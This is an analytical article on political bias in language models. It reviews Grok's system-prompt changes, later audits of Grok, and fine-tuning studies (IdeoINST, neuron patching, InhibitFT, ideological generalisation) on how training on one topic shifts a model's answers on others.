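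The comparison with the business version cannot show which instruction mattered, because that version removes all of them at once. A stricter control would keep a prompt of the same length and tone and delete only the political lines. The business version may also have seemed neutral because it declined to take sides more often. Unless reporters asked it the questions on each date, the comparison also cannot show whether the underlying model changed between May and July.

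### Few questions and a new model

With 41 questions, "more than half" means at least 21 and "about a third" means about 14. If 21 answers moved right and 14 moved left, that is weak evidence of a general tendency to move right. Tossing a coin for each of the 35 would give a split at least that uneven about 31% of the time. Even for a split of 27 to 14, the chance would be about 6%. The pattern of shifts by subject is more striking, but the finding on social issues is based on 14 questions at most, several of them probably related.

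A model can answer the same question differently from one run to the next, and averaging many runs shows whether a shift on that question is real. Suppose reporters collected 4,000 answers from five versions of Grok, or about 20 per question from each version. If each version gave the conservative answer about half the time, the difference between two versions on a question would have a standard error of about 16 percentage points, so a small shift could easily be noise. More runs would reduce this error, but they would not show whether answers to another question about abortion would have shifted the same way.

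Grok 4 was released on 9 July, two days before the date of the main result. Neither The Decoder nor heise specifies whether the reporters ran every historical prompt on the same model. If they did, the release does not affect their comparison, but the May prompt may have been tested on a model that was not in use in May. If they used Grok 3 for the early prompts and Grok 4 for the later ones, the shift combines the effects of new instructions and new weights. Running the May and July prompts on both models and comparing all four combinations would separate the two effects.

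Monitoring from outside also can't show whether a change in a chatbot came from its system prompt or the model itself. Kröger and Barkett tested a method that compares a chatbot's answers to the same questions at two times, converting them into vectors and checking whether the two sets differ by more than chance. With Grok 4's real system prompt, it detected an added conservative Christian slant in all 37 cases and raised no false alarms in 13 unchanged ones. But the method assumes that the model stays fixed, and even typing errors in a prompt can set it off.

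### Why a third of the answers may have moved left

Whether these shifts count as spillover depends on what xAI was trying to change. If it was targeting Grok's economic views or trust in the media, then movement on abortion is spillover, and leftward movement is an inversion. But Musk complained that Grok was too "woke", a word people mostly use about social issues. If xAI was targeting social views, the edits moved some of those views in the opposite direction from the one it intended.

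The edits may have made Grok more willing to take sides, in which case its training would determine which side it took. eWeek reports that researchers trace the left lean of most chatbots partly to training that rewards "kind and fair" responses. Such training could especially affect answers about discrimination. The business version's neutral answers are evidence against this explanation, unless that version was neutral because it declined to give opinions. Refusal rates for each subject would help settle the question.

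Alternatively, the instructions may have led Grok to adopt a persona, a character whose opinions tend to occur together. A libertarian who distrusts institutions would oppose both government spending and abortion bans. This explanation fits the results on the economy and abortion, but not those on discrimination, because libertarians often oppose anti-discrimination rules for private businesses.

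The demand for substantiated claims could also have had opposite effects on different subjects, if the model's training data contained more evidence for left-leaning answers on discrimination than on taxes. Or the leftward shifts could come from the correction after 8 July, if xAI only partly reversed it. New weights or sampling noise could also explain the pattern. Grok 4 searched for Musk's posts before answering on subjects such as abortion, according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025), but this does not help explain the pattern, because it should have moved those answers toward Musk's views rather than to the left.

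### Later audits

Studies from 2026 place Grok to the right of other models, including on social issues. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026) compared six models on 107 propositions from Swedish politics, and Grok's answers correlated least with the others'. Grok scored −0.46 on introducing a third legal gender, while the other five averaged +0.83. It was also more favourable to burqa bans and to life sentences for teenagers. Grokipedia, the encyclopedia that xAI generates with Grok, treats most politicians favourably, but *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) found that this favourable treatment was strongest for the economic right and weaker for politicians with socially liberal views. The leftward shift of July 2025 may not have lasted, or it may have been too small to bring Grok level with other models.

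In *PoliticsBench*, which scores models from −100 (conservative) to +100 (liberal), Grok averaged −7.8, which was not significantly different from zero. Its scores varied nearly four times as much as those of most other models.

The source of Grok's lean is still hard to find. Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d'Elon Musk* (2026) describes an October 2026 audit by the research studio Convovo and a Cornell professor, in which Grok recommended the Republican in 92% of nearly 500 races. Without web access, it refused to choose in 27 of 30 cases, so much of the lean seems to depend on what it finds when it searches. The researchers also found extra, hidden instructions in some requests. A version of Grok without a visible prompt may therefore still receive instructions, which would weaken any new comparison like the one with the business version.

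Timoneda (2026) came closest to repeating the Times test in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, which used the same scripted conversations with Grok 3 in February 2026 and Grok 4.3 in July. Simulated users revealed their politics and then asked about abortion. On a scale where 10 means legal in all cases, Grok 3's answers averaged 9.2 for strongly liberal users and 1.9 for moderately conservative ones. Grok 4.3's answers averaged between 3.9 and 4.7 for liberals and about 3.6 for moderate conservatives. The answers had therefore moved right for liberals and left for moderate conservatives, though Grok 3 had rarely taken a position with conservatives. With refusals counted as 5, the overall average was 5.1 for Grok 3 and 4.7 for Grok 4.3, which hides nearly all of these shifts.

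Grok was also the only one of six systems whose answers on gun control varied with what the user had revealed about abortion, though the effect was small. A survey question that includes no information about the user captures only one of the positions Grok may take. Timoneda could not tell whether xAI had intended the change between versions, and nobody can repeat the Grok 3 tests because that model is no longer available to query.

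## Fine-tuning on one political topic and the neurons that carry it to others

xAI changed Grok's instructions and its underlying model within days of each other, so outsiders could not tell which change had moved which answers. Researchers who fine-tune a model themselves can avoid this problem. They can train it on questions about one political topic, such as immigration, and then see what happens to its answers on guns or taxes.

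### The IdeoINST dataset

For this purpose, Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?*, built IdeoINST, a dataset of about 6,000 questions on six topics: crime and guns, economy and inequality, gender and sexuality, immigration, race, and science. They started with Pew Research Center survey questions and had GPT-4 write new ones until each topic had at least 1,000, dropping any too similar to earlier ones. GPT-4 then wrote two short answers to each question, one left-leaning and one right-leaning, without naming the political side.

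The team fine-tuned Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5 on about 1,000 answers per run, all from one side of one topic, which made 12 versions of each model. Before each run, GPT-3.5 removed training questions that also touched on the other five topics. The fine-tuned models then answered questions on all six topics, and GPT-4 labelled each answer left, neutral or right. A model's score on a topic is the share of right-leaning answers minus the share of left-leaning ones, so it runs from −1 to +1. Three human annotators labelled a sample of answers and agreed with GPT-4 fairly well (Cohen's kappa was 0.70 to 0.73, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

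Every version of both models moved in the intended direction on the topic it was trained on, and scores on most other topics moved the same way. The table shows how far Llama-2-7B's scores shifted after right-leaning training, calculated from the shares of left, neutral and right answers that Chen and colleagues report. Positive numbers are shifts to the right.

| Trained on | Guns | Economy | Gender | Immigration | Race | Science |
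|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime and guns | +0.92 | +0.93 | +0.44 | 0.00 | +0.81 | +0.01 |
| Economy | +0.54 | +1.54 | +0.87 | +0.22 | +1.22 | +0.27 |
| Gender | +0.23 | +1.25 | +1.12 | +0.24 | +1.16 | +0.09 |
| Immigration | −0.20 | +0.48 | +0.70 | +0.90 | +0.64 | −0.06 |
| Race | +0.45 | +1.34 | +0.90 | +0.11 | +1.34 | +0.16 |
| Science | +0.46 | +1.15 | +0.79 | +0.14 | +0.99 | +0.34 |
| *Score before training* | −0.06 | −0.66 | −0.78 | −0.02 | −0.83 | 0.00 |

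Transfer between topics was very uneven. Fine-tuning on right-leaning answers about race moved the economy score as far as the race score. Fine-tuning on answers about science moved the economy score more than three times as far as the science score. Answers about guns had no net effect on the immigration score, and answers about immigration moved the gun score slightly to the left.

Part of the unevenness comes from where the scores started. Llama-2-7B leaned clearly left on the economy, gender and race, so it had more room to move right on those topics. But its immigration score could still have moved a full point to the right, and right-leaning training on other topics moved it by no more than 0.24. Training on other topics could shift the score more than that, since left-leaning training on any of them moved it more than 0.7 to the left.

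### The inversion on guns

After training on immigration, the model shifted left on guns because it became neutral on some questions where it had taken the right-leaning side. Right-leaning answers fell from 46% to 27%, and neutral ones rose from 2% to 21%. Left-leaning answers stayed at 52%, so the shift was not a true inversion.

A similar change produced the zero in the top row. After training on guns, left-leaning and right-leaning answers on immigration each fell by about nine percentage points, so the two decreases cancel out in the score. Neutral answers rose from 2% to 20%.

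After training on the same immigration answers, GPT-3.5 moved right on all five other topics, by 0.68 on science, 0.75 on guns and more than 1.2 on the rest. The data alone therefore doesn't explain why Llama-2-7B's right-leaning answers on guns weakened; the cause was specific to that model or its training run.

### How separate the topics are

The filter Chen and colleagues used checked only the questions, so the answers can still bring in arguments from other topics. One right-leaning science answer they print, on global warming, warns against harming businesses and jobs and recommends market-based solutions. A model trained on it is learning a conservative position on the economy directly. The right-leaning answers on race often appeal to merit and individual responsibility, which are also common arguments against redistribution. This could explain why training on race and science moved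 the economy score so much, even though Chen and colleagues describe some of the topics as unrelated. A stricter filter would also remove answers that use arguments from another topic.

The right-leaning and left-leaning answers also differ in style. In the 13 pairs of example answers that the paper prints, seven of the right-leaning answers and none of the left-leaning ones begin with "While", conceding a point before disagreeing. A model could learn to make such concessions on every topic, and GPT-4 might then label its answers neutral or right-leaning. GPT-4 labeled 64% of the right-leaning training answers on science and 49% of those on gender as neutral.

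To check whether their models had only learned partisan phrasing, Chen and colleagues gave them the propositions of the Political Compass Test and had a different judge, Claude 3 Sonnet, label the answers. All versions still moved in the direction of their training. But right-leaning training on race moved Llama-2-7B only 0.03 to the right on these propositions, and no topic moved it more than 0.34, while GPT-3.5 moved between 0.63 and 0.89. The spillover in GPT-3.5 therefore largely persists on questions from another source, but much of the rightward spillover in Llama-2-7B may depend on how IdeoINST phrases its questions.

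Fine-tuning on only 100 left-leaning answers about gender lowered Llama-2-7B's immigration score to about −0.7. Mixing 1,000 partisan answers into roughly 50 times as many general-purpose ones still moved its scores on other topics substantially. The general-purpose data alone also moved the model somewhat to the left, so a comparison with the model before fine-tuning would slightly understate the effect of the right-leaning answers.

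### Feed-forward neurons

These results show that training on one topic changes answers on others, but not how. Jiayi Zhang, Shu Yang and colleagues looked for the mechanism inside the network in *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models* (2025, presented at ACL 2026). They call this spillover "cross-topic coupling". They trained four open models (Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-3B) on IdeoINST.

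Each layer of a transformer has two main parts. Attention moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward network then processes each token separately. The feed-forward network reads the residual stream, the running list of numbers that all layers add to, and computes a much longer list from it. Each number in the longer list is the activation of one neuron. Every neuron also has a fixed set of output weights, which determine what it adds to the stream when it is active:

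output = Σ aₙ(h) vₙ

Here h is the residual stream at one token, aₙ(h) is the activation of neuron n, and vₙ is its list of output weights. A neuron with an activation near zero adds almost nothing. Llama-3.1-8B has 14,336 neurons in each of its 32 layers, or about 459,000 in total.

To find the neurons involved in politics, Zhang, Yang and colleagues compared twins. For each topic they fine-tuned one copy of the model on the left-leaning answers and another on the right-leaning answers. They ran both twins on the same text and gave each neuron an activation difference score:

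score(n) = ‖aₙ(left twin) − aₙ(right twin)‖

In this formula, aₙ stands for the activations of neuron n over all the text, and the bars measure the distance between the two sets of activations. The two models were trained on the same questions and differed only in the answers they learned, so a neuron with a high score responds to something that distinguishes the left-leaning answers from the right-leaning ones.

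The team kept the top 5% of neurons for each topic, which gave six overlapping sets. The neurons that appear in all six sets are the general political neurons, and they make up about 4.35% of all neurons. The rest of each set, about 0.65% of all neurons, are the topic-specific neurons. In a model the size of Llama-3.1-8B, this would mean about 20,000 general neurons, plus about 3,000 topic-specific ones per topic. Both types are in the middle and later layers.

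About 87% of the neurons selected for guns were also selected for immigration, science and the other three topics, whereas six random sets of this size would have almost no neurons in common. The models may well use the same neurons for left-right politics on every topic. But neurons that have large activations on almost any text would also tend to get high scores for every pair of twins, as would neurons that respond to concessions beginning with "While". Testing twins that differ only in tone would show how much of the overlap has causes other than politics.

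### Copying activations into the original model

A difference in activation does not prove that a neuron influences the answers. To test this, the team used activation patching. They ran the original model while replacing the activations of the selected neurons with those from a right-tuned model, without changing its weights or patching any other neurons. If the answers move right, the copied activations are enough to cause at least part of the shift.

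All four original models leaned left overall. Llama-3.1-8B scored −0.78 on both race and the economy, −0.58 on gender, −0.39 on immigration, −0.23 on crime and −0.21 on science. Copying in the general neurons shifted answers across topics, including ones the right-tuned model had not trained on, while copying in the topic-specific neurons mainly shifted answers on their own topic. This pattern held for all four models. The neurons found with IdeoINST also affected answers to the Political Compass Test and the IDRlabs Ideologies Test.

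This is good evidence that the selected neurons can change the political lean of an answer. The contrast between the two types is harder to interpret because the general set is almost seven times as large. Replacing 4.35% of a model's neurons should usually have wider effects than replacing 0.65%, whatever the neurons do. The fairest comparison would copy the same number of neurons of each type.

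### Freezing the general neurons

Zhang, Yang and colleagues then tried to prevent the spillover with a training method called InhibitFT. It finds the general neurons, freezes their output weights, and fine-tunes all the other weights on one topic. This is meant to make the model learn the new position through its topic-specific neurons, which should affect other topics less. *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning* (2025) has a similar aim, also without changing the training data, and reports models that learned to write insecure code without becoming broadly misaligned.

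The team measured spillover as the root mean square of the shifts on the five topics that were not in the training data:

R = √( (1/5) Σ (score after training − score before)² )

Squaring the shifts keeps opposite changes from cancelling out. In the immigration row of the Llama-2-7B table, the ordinary average of the five side effects is 0.31, while R is 0.48. But R does not show which topics shifted or in which direction, and it does not distinguish inversions from other shifts.

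The next table gives R for Llama-3.1-8B after right-leaning training. As a control, the team also froze randomly selected neurons.

| Trained on | Ordinary training | Random neurons frozen | General neurons frozen | Reduction from ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime and guns | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.43 | 49% |
| Race | 0.52 | 0.72 | 0.28 | 46% |
| Economy | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.44 | 36% |
| Immigration | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.48 | 29% |
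| Gender | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.40 | 21% |
| Science | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.51 | 8% |

The paper reports that the target topic still moved about as far as with ordinary training. Freezing the general neurons reduced R in all 24 combinations of model and training topic. Freezing random neurons changed R by less than 0.08 in 23 of them, so most of the reductions are too large to be a side effect of freezing part of the network. Four of the reductions, including the one for science in the table, were below 0.08 and could be noise.

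The abstract gives the average reduction as 20%, but the figures in the paper imply a larger one. Averaged over the six topics, R fell by 31% in Llama-3.1-8B, 38% in Llama-3.2-3B, 35% in Qwen2.5-3B and 36% in Qwen2.5-7B. For three of the four models, the published percentage matches the average absolute drop in R. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, R fell by an average of 0.207, and the paper reports a reduction of 20.6%. The 20% in the abstract is probably a drop of about 0.2 points on the score scale, written as a percentage. If so, about two thirds of the spillover remains after freezing, instead of four fifths.

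How much freezing helps depends on both the topic and the model. In Llama-3.1-8B, it reduced spillover from guns the most and spillover from science the least. In Llama-3.2-3B, it reduced spillover from race by 62% and from immigration by 12%. If the same general neurons carried all cross-topic effects, these reductions should be more similar.

### What carries the rest

Some of the remaining spillover may pass through the general neurons. InhibitFT freezes their output weights, but the activations that multiply these weights can change. If training alters an earlier layer, a frozen neuron receives different input and may add its unchanged output vector on questions where it used to be inactive. The method selects neurons because their activations differ between the twins, and this difference may originate elsewhere in the network.

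The effects of fine-tuning on one topic may also reach others through attention, which InhibitFT leaves free to change. Tianyi Zhang (2025), in *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, found that political ideology can also be read from attention heads, the units that make up the attention part of a layer.

A third gap comes from how topic-specific neurons are defined. A general neuron must be in the top 5% for all six topics. A neuron that is in the top 5% for race, the economy, gender, immigration and guns but narrowly misses the cutoff for science therefore counts as topic-specific for each of those five. InhibitFT does not freeze it, so training on race can change it and, as a result, change answers on the economy. Neurons shared by two or three topics could produce the uneven spillover seen with IdeoINST, where race is closely tied to the economy but guns are hardly tied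 to immigration. Counting the topics each neuron belongs to would show how common shared neurons are, and freezing only those shared by race and the economy would test whether they link the two topics.

Freezing more neurons did not reduce spillover further. When the team raised the threshold from the top 5% to the top 25% for each topic, spillover from guns in Llama-3.1-8B rose from 0.43 to 0.70, compared with 0.85 in ordinary training. The team attributes this to the looser threshold separating general from topic-specific neurons less precisely. But the larger set contains all of the smaller one, so the original general neurons were still frozen, and spillover must also occur through other parts of the network. With many formerly topic-specific neurons frozen too, the model probably had to learn the new position through parts that also affect other topics.

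### A judge with two labels

The measurements also depend on which labels the judge can assign. Chen and colleagues let it label an answer neutral, but Zhang, Yang and colleagues allowed only left and right. Zhang, Yang and colleagues also instructed the models to write answers that let a reader infer a leaning. Their scores therefore measure which side a model takes when it is required to choose.

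Using a judge with only two labels can matter a lot when training makes answers more neutral. After immigration training, 52% of Llama-2-7B's answers on guns leaned left, 27% leaned right and 21% were neutral. A two-label judge would have to count the neutral answers as left or right. The score would be −0.46 if it counted them all as left-leaning and −0.04 if it counted them all as right-leaning. Since the model scored −0.06 before training, the same answers could count as a strong inversion or as almost no change. Similarly, a low R after InhibitFT could hide a rise in neutral answers, and a high R could exaggerate it.

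Two labels, left and right, also miss changes within a side. In *Adopting Beliefs or Superficial Mimicry?*, Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos (2025) argue that this split oversimplifies politics, and they instead fine-tuned models toward five positions, using statements by 447 American politicians. On energy, their progressive-left position is to ban fossil fuels immediately, while their left-wing position is to move gradually to renewables. A model could shift from one to the other without changing its two-label score. They found that fine-tuning made models noticeably better at representing such distinctions, so spillover within a side is a realistic possibility.

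### Why some topics move more than others

Differences between topics may also reflect how stable the model's original positions were. *PReSS* (2025) found that when researchers prompt or fine-tune models to adopt the opposite ideology, the models tend to change stances that were unstable beforehand and keep the stable ones. If so, fine-tuning on race might move the economy score a lot because the model's positions on the economy were easy to change, even if the network has no special link between the two topics.

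The results for Llama-2-7B fit this explanation only in part. The model's answers on immigration were split about evenly between left and right, which suggests an unstable stance, but they moved left easily and barely moved right. Its answers on the economy leaned left 83% of the time and still moved a long way to the right. An even split can also come from stable views, if the model always answers left on some questions and right on others. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to ask each question many times before training and compare the stable and unstable answers within a topic.

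A newer experiment avoids some of the problems with IdeoINST because it uses real survey questions and does not need a judge. In *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of models on simulated user feedback. One copy in each pair learned from an audience of 90% Democrats and 10% Republicans, and the other from the reverse. They sorted the questions into four domains: the economy and welfare, foreign policy, cultural issues such as immigration, and the workings of government and the media. They left each domain in turn out of the training data and tested the models only on the omitted domain.

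Much of the partisan difference between the two copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B carried over to subjects they had not trained on. The copies chose different answers to 34% or 40% of the questions, depending on the prompt format. Some of these differences could come from randomness in training, so Törnberg and colleagues also measured whether the copy with the mostly Democratic audience chose answers that Democrats favour more. It did in every run, and the gap ranged from about two thirds to more than four fifths of the gap found when the training data covered all four domains.

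The other models behaved differently. Mistral-7B showed a consistent partisan shift mainly on economic policy and welfare. The copies of GPT-OSS-20B, OpenAI's open model, often disagreed, but the direction of the disagreement changed with the domain and the prompt. There were only eight test questions on foreign policy and 31 on the economy, so some of the variation is probably noise. But models also differed with IdeoINST, where training on the same immigration answers moved GPT-3.5 to the right on guns and Llama-2-7B slightly to the left. Which topics move together depends on the model as well as on the politics of the training data.

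## Fine-tuning on economics, music and food safety

The answers in IdeoINST contain explicit arguments about immigration, race and guns, so a model trained on them learns politics directly. A company is more likely to fine-tune a model on drier material, such as explanations of tax policy or advice for managers. Graham and colleagues asked whether training on such material also changes a model's answers on political subjects that the material never mentions. They call this effect ideological generalisation and suggest that the model infers an ideological identity from the training answers and applies it to other subjects.

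### Datasets of 50 to 200 answers

The main experiment uses 200 technical questions on economics, such as what determines the best tax base. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 wrote a right-leaning, a left-leaning and a balanced answer to each question in a single reply. Its instructions defined the right-leaning slant by a school of economics that stresses incentives and government failures, and the left-leaning slant by one that stresses market failures and the distribution of income. They also banned party names, politicians, culture-war subjects and moralising about fairness or freedom. On the tax question, the right-leaning answer recommends low rates on a narrow base and warns against taxing capital, while the left-leaning answer recommends progressive taxes on a broad range of income, including capital gains.

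Graham and colleagues used Claude models to write datasets because a model can pick up hidden traits from text that a model of its own family generated. The table lists all of these datasets.

| Subject | Versions | Answers per version |
|---|---|---|
| Economics | Right, left, balanced, each in an academic and a chat-assistant tone | 200 |
| Business and finance ("Applied") | Right, left, balanced | 62 |
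| Favourite music | Right-coded, left-coded | 100 |
| Taste in music | Classical, popular, each in an academic and a chat-assistant tone | About 150 |
| Food safety | Scientific, wellness-toned, pseudoscientific | 100 |
| Workplace advice | One version, focused on diversity and inclusion | About 50 |
| Supplement sales | One version, promotional | 50 |

The team reviewed every answer and judged all of them factually defensible except the pseudoscience, which is deliberately false. All the datasets passed OpenAI's moderation check. The team then trained a separate copy of GPT-4.1 on each dataset for four passes. Each training example consisted of a user's question and an answer, with no system prompt. The original model scored 94.6% on GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems. The pseudoscience model scored 16 percentage points lower, but the other fine-tuned models stayed within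 one point of the original, so a general loss of ability can't explain the changes in their answers.

### Breadth and amplification

To measure spillover, Graham and colleagues had the original and the fine-tuned model answer each test question several times, and had GPT-4.1 score the answers from 0 (right) to 1 (left). The shift on subject k for question p is

Δₖ(p) = s̄ₖ(p, fine-tuned model) − s̄ₖ(p, original model)

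where s̄ₖ is a model's average score on that question. A negative number is a shift to the right. Averaging over all the questions on a subject gives the shift for that subject.

Breadth is the range of subjects whose shift is clearly different from zero. The team resampled the questions 10,000 times and counted a shift as clear if the middle 95% of the resulting averages excluded zero. This accounts for chance in the choice of questions but not in training, since each dataset produced only one model.

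Amplification is the shift after fine-tuning minus the shift from few-shot prompting with examples from the same dataset. It is meant to separate what fine-tuning adds from associations that a prompt can already bring out.

### Shifts by subject

In the paper's summary, the left-leaning economics model (Econ-Left) moved 0.17 to the left on average and the right-leaning one (Econ-Right) moved 0.19 to the right. In an appendix with five answers per question, both shifts were 0.20. The table uses the appendix figures and adds two of the music models.

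| Subject | Econ-Right | Econ-Balanced | Econ-Left | Music-Right | Music-Classical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal justice | −0.32 | −0.11 | +0.20 | −0.30 | −0.04 |
| Non-Western politics | −0.23 | −0.04 | +0.20 | −0.27 | +0.10 |
| Environment | −0.25 | −0.10 | +0.17 | −0.31 | +0.08 |
| Science and technology | −0.18 | −0.04 | +0.21 | −0.11 | 0.00 |
| Moral questions | −0.15 | −0.03 | +0.16 | −0.16 | −0.06 |
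| History before 1900 | −0.20 | −0.05 | +0.23 | −0.14 | −0.04 |
| Health | −0.17 | −0.05 | +0.23 | −0.18 | −0.01 |
| Education | −0.21 | −0.06 | +0.19 | −0.32 | −0.06 |
| Relationships | −0.19 | −0.03 | +0.15 | −0.25 | −0.19 |
| Cultural taste | −0.13 | −0.02 | +0.20 | −0.20 | −0.08 |

Econ-Right and Econ-Left moved clearly on all ten subjects. On eight everyday subjects, such as food and leisure, they moved about 0.13 on average. On the control questions about hobbies and practical skills, Econ-Right moved 0.02 and Econ-Left 0.05. The shifts therefore shrink as the questions get less political. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* (2026) similarly reports that models trained on liberal or conservative conversations showed smaller ideological shifts on questions further from the training topic.

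Econ-Right moved further on crime than on new economics questions, where it moved 0.26, so distance from economics does not explain the order within the table. GPT-4.1's original answers on crime averaged 0.65, further left than on any of the other nine subjects, so they had more room to move right.

### Why balanced answers moved the model right

Training on balanced answers seems to have made Econ-Balanced's other answers more balanced too. This explains its rightward shift more simply than Graham and colleagues' explanation, that the balanced answers had right-leaning implications. In their figures, the original model, GPT-4.1, had averages between 0.54 and 0.65 on the ten subjects, all left of the midpoint. Econ-Balanced's averages were all between 0.51 and 0.54, and it moved most on crime and the environment, where GPT-4.1 had leaned furthest left. One small exception was a set of six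 forced-choice questions about preserving identity, where GPT-4.1 already picked the left-leaning option only 25% of the time and Econ-Balanced picked it 10% of the time.

How far each model moved depends on the baseline. Econ-Right and Econ-Left moved equally far from the original GPT-4.1. But measured against Econ-Balanced, which shares their questions and tone, Econ-Left moved about 0.25 and Econ-Right about 0.15.

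The three tests that don't need a judge show how much the balanced data can account for. The first is the Political Compass Test. The second has 159 questions, each with one left-leaning and one right-leaning option, shown in both orders. The third, OpinionsQA, uses 1,506 questions from Pew surveys, and its score is positive when the model's answers are closer to Democrats' answers than to Republicans'.

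| Model | Compass, economic | Compass, social | Left-leaning choices | OpinionsQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | −8.38 | −8.10 | 70% | +0.047 |
| Econ-Balanced | −3.50 | −5.74 | 59% | +0.034 |
| Econ-Right | −4.00 | −6.62 | 42% | +0.008 |
| Econ-Right in assistant tone | +1.38 | −5.95 | 33% | −0.002 |
| Econ-Left | −10.00 | −9.49 | 86% | +0.072 |

On the compass, Econ-Balanced ended slightly further right and slightly less libertarian than Econ-Right. A researcher with only the compass and the original model for comparison would have attributed Econ-Right's shift to its right-leaning slant, even though balanced answers also produce that shift. On the other two tests, Econ-Balanced shifted roughly a third as far as Econ-Right, so the slant accounts for the rest of Econ-Right's shift.

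For the assistant versions, Claude rewrote the academic answers in ordinary chatbot language and kept the arguments. In every column of the table, the assistant version of Econ-Right is further right than the academic one. On the German Wahl-O-Mat, too, the academic version still agreed most with the Greens, as GPT-4.1 had, while the assistant version agreed most with the pro-market FDP. But when a judge scored free-text answers, the assistant version moved only 0.13 to the right on average, compared with 0.20 for the academic one, and Graham and colleagues conclude that an assistant tone weakens the effect. The friendlier tone may have softened how the model expressed its opinions in prose without softening the opinions it picked from a list. If so, a developer who only reads sample answers could miss much of the shift.

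Graham and colleagues also asked the models 160 forced-choice questions unrelated to politics, about physical directions such as which way to turn at a fork or stir a pot. Right-trained models chose right, clockwise and starboard more often, and left-trained models chose left and counterclockwise. Neither group's choices between east and west changed. The training had apparently strengthened an association with the word "right" and a few related terms, but not with east, the right-hand side of a map. The team considers this effect probably shallow. A shift on an unrelated question can therefore come from a link between words.

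### Country music and classical music

The music datasets contain no discussion of policy. The answers in Music-Right express a preference for country over hip-hop and sound like a conservative, working-class American. Those in Music-Left express a preference for pop, indie and hip-hop. Fine-tuning on these 100 short answers moved GPT-4.1 about as far as fine-tuning on the 200 about economics, by an average of 0.22 to the right for Music-Right and 0.15 to the left for Music-Left. The model trained on Music-Right was the only one the team placed in the right-authoritarian quarter of the compass, at (+3.38, +6.10). On the Wahl-O-Mat, its answers most closely matched the positions of the AfD, the party furthest to the right in the German parliament.

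The music answers also express some social attitudes, though. Asked what to play for children, Music-Right recommends Johnny Cash and songs with "lyrics that aren't filthy". This is mildly socially conservative, and training on a hundred answers like it could teach a model social attitudes as well as musical taste. Six judge models from different companies labeled the music answers and the forced-choice options as left or right without seeing the team's labels, and they matched those labels 92% of the time. Language models can therefore easily detect the political associations, even in text about music.

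Music-Classical gave the most uneven result. Its training answers come from a snobbish connoisseur who believes some tastes are better than others. The model moved clearly right on relationships, cultural taste and moral questions, and clearly left on the environment and non-Western politics. Its shift on the other five subjects could be zero. The average over all ten subjects is −0.03, which hides these shifts because they mostly cancel out.

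Some of this pattern may come from the scoring instructions, which count "deference to established hierarchies" as right-leaning. A snob ranks people and their tastes, so snobbish advice about friends or furniture can score as conservative without containing a political opinion. The rightward shifts are largest on relationships, social norms and daily life, where snobbery is easiest to express, and absent on health and technology. Three other judges largely agreed with GPT-4.1 about the economics models, but they received the same instructions, so their agreement doesn't rule out a problem with the instructions.

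The leftward shift on the environment is harder to explain as an effect of the instructions, which would not reward snobbery on that topic. The shift also appeared in the assistant-toned version, but at 0.06 it was barely distinguishable from zero.

### Business advice and workplace policy

To test training data closer to what a company might use, the team trained models on 62 questions about business finance, such as whether to issue bonds or borrow from a bank. The right-leaning version moved 0.14 to the right and the left-leaning version moved 0.13 to the left, about three quarters of the shifts from academic economics. A model trained on about 50 answers for HR managers moved 0.15 to the left, 90% of Econ-Left's shift.

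Graham and colleagues describe the slant in these datasets as incidental to the task, but they instructed Claude to write the finance answers from a "market-oriented" and a "progressive-institutional" perspective. That slant was deliberate, though hard to notice, and ordinary business advice might lack it. The HR answers discuss pronouns, harassment and why women leave their jobs, so a leftward shift on social questions is less surprising after training on them than after training on tax policy.

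Text written by people has a similar effect. The team trained one model on 147 questions and answers published by conservative and libertarian think tanks such as the Heritage Foundation, and another on 92 from progressive think tanks. The first model moved 0.07 to the right and the second moved 0.11 to the left. Because the texts are openly political and cover several subjects, including guns and immigration, these results mainly show that the shifts don't depend on machine-written answers.

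### Five examples in a prompt

For the few-shot comparison, Graham and colleagues put five random training examples into the system prompt of the original GPT-4.1. They presented the examples as the model's own earlier answers and told it to keep the same perspective and values "across all topics". The spillover was weaker without this wording, so including it makes the comparison fairer to prompting. Framing also mattered in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), where harmful examples affected some models' answers to unrelated questions when the prompt presented them as behaviour to continue, but hardly at all when it presented the same text as documents.

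The table compares the two methods on new economics questions and on six of the ten other subjects. Its fine-tuning figures come from a separate set of answers, so they differ slightly from the earlier ones.

| Subject | Econ-Right | Five right-leaning examples | Econ-Left | Five left-leaning examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economics | −0.26 | −0.21 | +0.24 | +0.17 |
| Criminal justice | −0.31 | +0.11 | +0.18 | +0.19 |
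| Environment | −0.22 | −0.11 | +0.19 | +0.15 |
| Education | −0.25 | −0.04 | +0.21 | +0.17 |
| Health | −0.18 | +0.02 | +0.24 | +0.19 |
| History before 1900 | −0.22 | +0.01 | +0.22 | +0.12 |
| Cultural taste | −0.11 | −0.04 | +0.21 | +0.15 |

On economics, prompting recovered most of the effect of fine-tuning. On other subjects, the left-leaning examples still recovered about three quarters of the fine-tuning effect, but the right-leaning examples had an average effect close to zero. On crime, the right-leaning examples moved the model to the left, even when results were averaged over five different draws of examples.

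The likely reason is that any such prompt also pushes GPT-4.1 somewhat to the left outside economics. Five answers from Music-Classical, which have no obvious political side, moved it left by 0.19 on crime and 0.17 on the environment. Perhaps the examples make the model more likely to state opinions, and its default opinions lean left. Comparing the left-leaning and right-leaning prompts removes any push they share. On economics, the gap between the two prompts was 0.38, about three quarters of the gap between the two fine-tuned models. Averaged over the ten other subjects, it was 0.16, or two fifths of the fine-tuned gap. So the slant of examples in a prompt does carry over to other subjects, though much less than after fine-tuning.

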